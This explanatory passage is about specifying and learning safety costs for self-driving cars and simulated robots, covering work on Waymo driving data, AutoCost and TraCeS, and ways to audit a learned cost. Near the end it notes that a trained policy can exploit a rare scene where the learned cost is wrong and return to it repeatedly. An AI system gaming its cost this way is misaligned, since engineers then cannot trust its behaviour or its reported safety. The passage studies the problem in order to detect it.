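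The designers still chose what counts as unsafe and how the cost grows with danger. For instance, they set the cost of following another vehicle at a time gap of h seconds to exp(−h²), which is 0.78 at half a second, 0.37 at one second and 0.02 at two, whatever the recordings contain. If drivers were much more uneasy at one and a half seconds than this curve implies, no weight could reproduce that unease.

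Huang and colleagues report that learning the weights was crucial for ranking paths the way human drivers do. But their main measure was closeness to the recorded driving, so a car scores worse if it leaves more room than the recorded driver did, even if it is safer.

The recordings came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of city driving. The researchers learned the weights only from the tracks of the self-driving cars that made the recordings, because those tracks contained no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. If software was driving those cars, the learned weights partly reflect Waymo's planner. The researchers also left out tracks with an average speed below 3 metres per second, such as those of cars waiting at red lights. This removed many of the long waits that could show how much delay a driver accepts to avoid a risk.

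### What crash-free driving can't teach

Recordings of good driving show that people avoid collisions but reveal little about how heavily to penalise one. Suppose a driver can choose between a safe path with a cost of 1 and a path that leads to a collision and has a cost of w. The formula predicts that the driver will choose the collision 1.8 per cent of the time if w is 5, about once in 8,100 choices if w is 10, and practically never if w is 100. If the recordings contain 1,000 such choices, the chance that all of them are safe is 88 per cent if w is 10 and practically 100 per cent if w is 100. Recordings with no collisions can rule out a w of 5 but barely distinguish between 10 and 100.

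In this example, every increase in w fits the recordings slightly better, so something other than the data has to limit w. Huang and colleagues add a small penalty for large weights to their training objective and stop after 500 steps. Their learning rate starts at 0.01 and shrinks by a tenth every 50 steps. Their optimiser normally changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so a weight can move by only about 3.3 during training. The training settings may therefore affect the collision weight as much as the recorded driving does.

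Ordinary driving contains indirect evidence about the penalty. A driver who lets a risky gap pass at the quiet junction shows that they will accept at least some delay to avoid a collision. But to use that evidence, the program needs a figure for the risk of each gap the driver refused. Recordings without crashes don't provide one, and the driver may not know the risk either.

Engineers can add missing examples, as Wulfmeier and colleagues did with artificial collisions. Baidu's planner tuning, described earlier, used randomly generated paths instead. Baidu's work shows that a learned cost can work on real vehicles, but not that it works better than a hand-designed one.

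### Letting a program search for the cost

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) starts from the observation that a cost limit of zero doesn't produce zero violations. Simulated robots kept entering forbidden areas when trained with either the Lagrangian method or constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which checks at every update whether the expected cost stays within the limit.

They first tried to fix this by hand. Setting the limit to −1, which no policy can meet, stopped the violations under CPO but greatly reduced the reward, and it made little difference under the Lagrangian method. They then added a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest forbidden area, similar to the clearance term in *REAP*. CPO again became safe but got little reward, while the Lagrangian robot had almost no violations and a satisfactory reward. How well a hand-designed cost works can therefore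 depend on the algorithm.

Their program searches for an extra cost to add to the original one. A neural network with only 41 parameters calculates it from the robot's distance sensors, and the search runs in rounds:

1. Create 50 networks with random parameters.
2. Train two robots with each network, one per algorithm.
3. Keep the five networks with the fewest violations. If more than five have none, keep the five with the highest reward.
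4. Make 50 new networks by randomly changing the parameters of those five, and repeat from step 2.

The winning network adds a cost just around each hazard, which amounts to a safety margin. When He and colleagues tuned such a margin by hand, tripling its size also eliminated violations, but the robot earned much less reward than with the searched cost. They suggest that the search did better because it chose among violation-free candidates by reward. That selection rule doesn't require a neural network, so a fair comparison would apply it to hand-tuned margins too. It would also allow them as many trials as the search, which takes 100 training runs per round.

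The cost found by search worked without changes on a second task, with a different kind of obstacle and on a robot car. On a four-legged robot, it eliminated violations only with the Lagrangian method, because CPO learned nothing useful on that robot with or without the extra cost. He and colleagues warn that the cost depends on features of their simulator and that other algorithms may need a more cautious one.

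This kind of search ranks candidates by their number of true violations, so a designer must first define what counts as a violation, such as a collision. The search could then help the designer choose how early the penalty should start. But the ranking puts safety strictly before reward, so in the first rounds a network that makes the robot stand still ranks above one that lets it work well with a single violation. The search also needs violations that are common enough to count, so rare crashes are as much a problem for it as for tuning by hand.

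Designers can also describe danger in words instead of a formula, as in the LORD reward. With LORD, a car barely moved until the reward also included a term for speed, so the designer still had to balance safety against progress.

### Checking a cost when nobody knows the right one

A learned cost is harder to inspect than a penalty of −100, which an engineer can read and dispute, because the learned cost may be spread over thousands of network parameters. In the tests with simulated robots and Driver cars, the researchers could tell that the learned cost worked only because they had the true cost to compare it with, and no true cost is available on a public road.

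But the tests that Knox and colleagues applied to hand-made rewards don't require one. They need only the returns of a few drives, and an engineer can calculate those with a learned cost as easily as with a written one. Suppose a completed drive earns 10 points at no safety cost, a drive that crashes halfway earns 5 points with a learned cost of 3, and a parked car earns nothing. If the multiplier has settled at 20, the crash drive returns 5 − 60 = −55, and the indifference point is

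10 / (10 + 55) = 15 per cent

That is about as lenient as the hand-designed reward in the intersection study. The engineer learns this without knowing the right crash penalty.

The limit, d, needs the same scrutiny. With d at 0.9, TraCeS may in principle accept one unacceptable drive in ten. If "unacceptable" means a collision, matching a sober teenage driver's collision rate on 10-kilometre trips would require a d of about 0.99987. Low and colleagues tested no limit above 0.99, and a network trained on a few thousand labelled drives would have hardly any examples for estimating such small risks.

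Comparing a good drive with a bad one, as suggested earlier for hand-made rewards, can also show that a learned cost measures the wrong thing, even when the network reproduces its training labels perfectly. In Driver, a cost that exactly copied the script's labels would be zero for both a slow overtake and a fast one if the cars stayed within the speed limit and outside the closeness zone.

People can also test the learned cost by labelling drives that the network wasn't trained on. Before policy training began, the TraCeS network agreed with 89 to 97 per cent of such labels, depending on the task. High average agreement isn't enough, because training pushes the policy towards any high-reward behaviour whose learned cost is too low. If the cost is wrong in one scene in 1,000, an engineer who checks 300 randomly chosen scenes has only a 26 per cent chance of finding the mistake, while the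 policy may learn to return to that scene repeatedly. People therefore also have to label drives from the final policy. If these labels reveal a mistake, the engineer has to correct the cost, retrain the policy and have people label its new drives.
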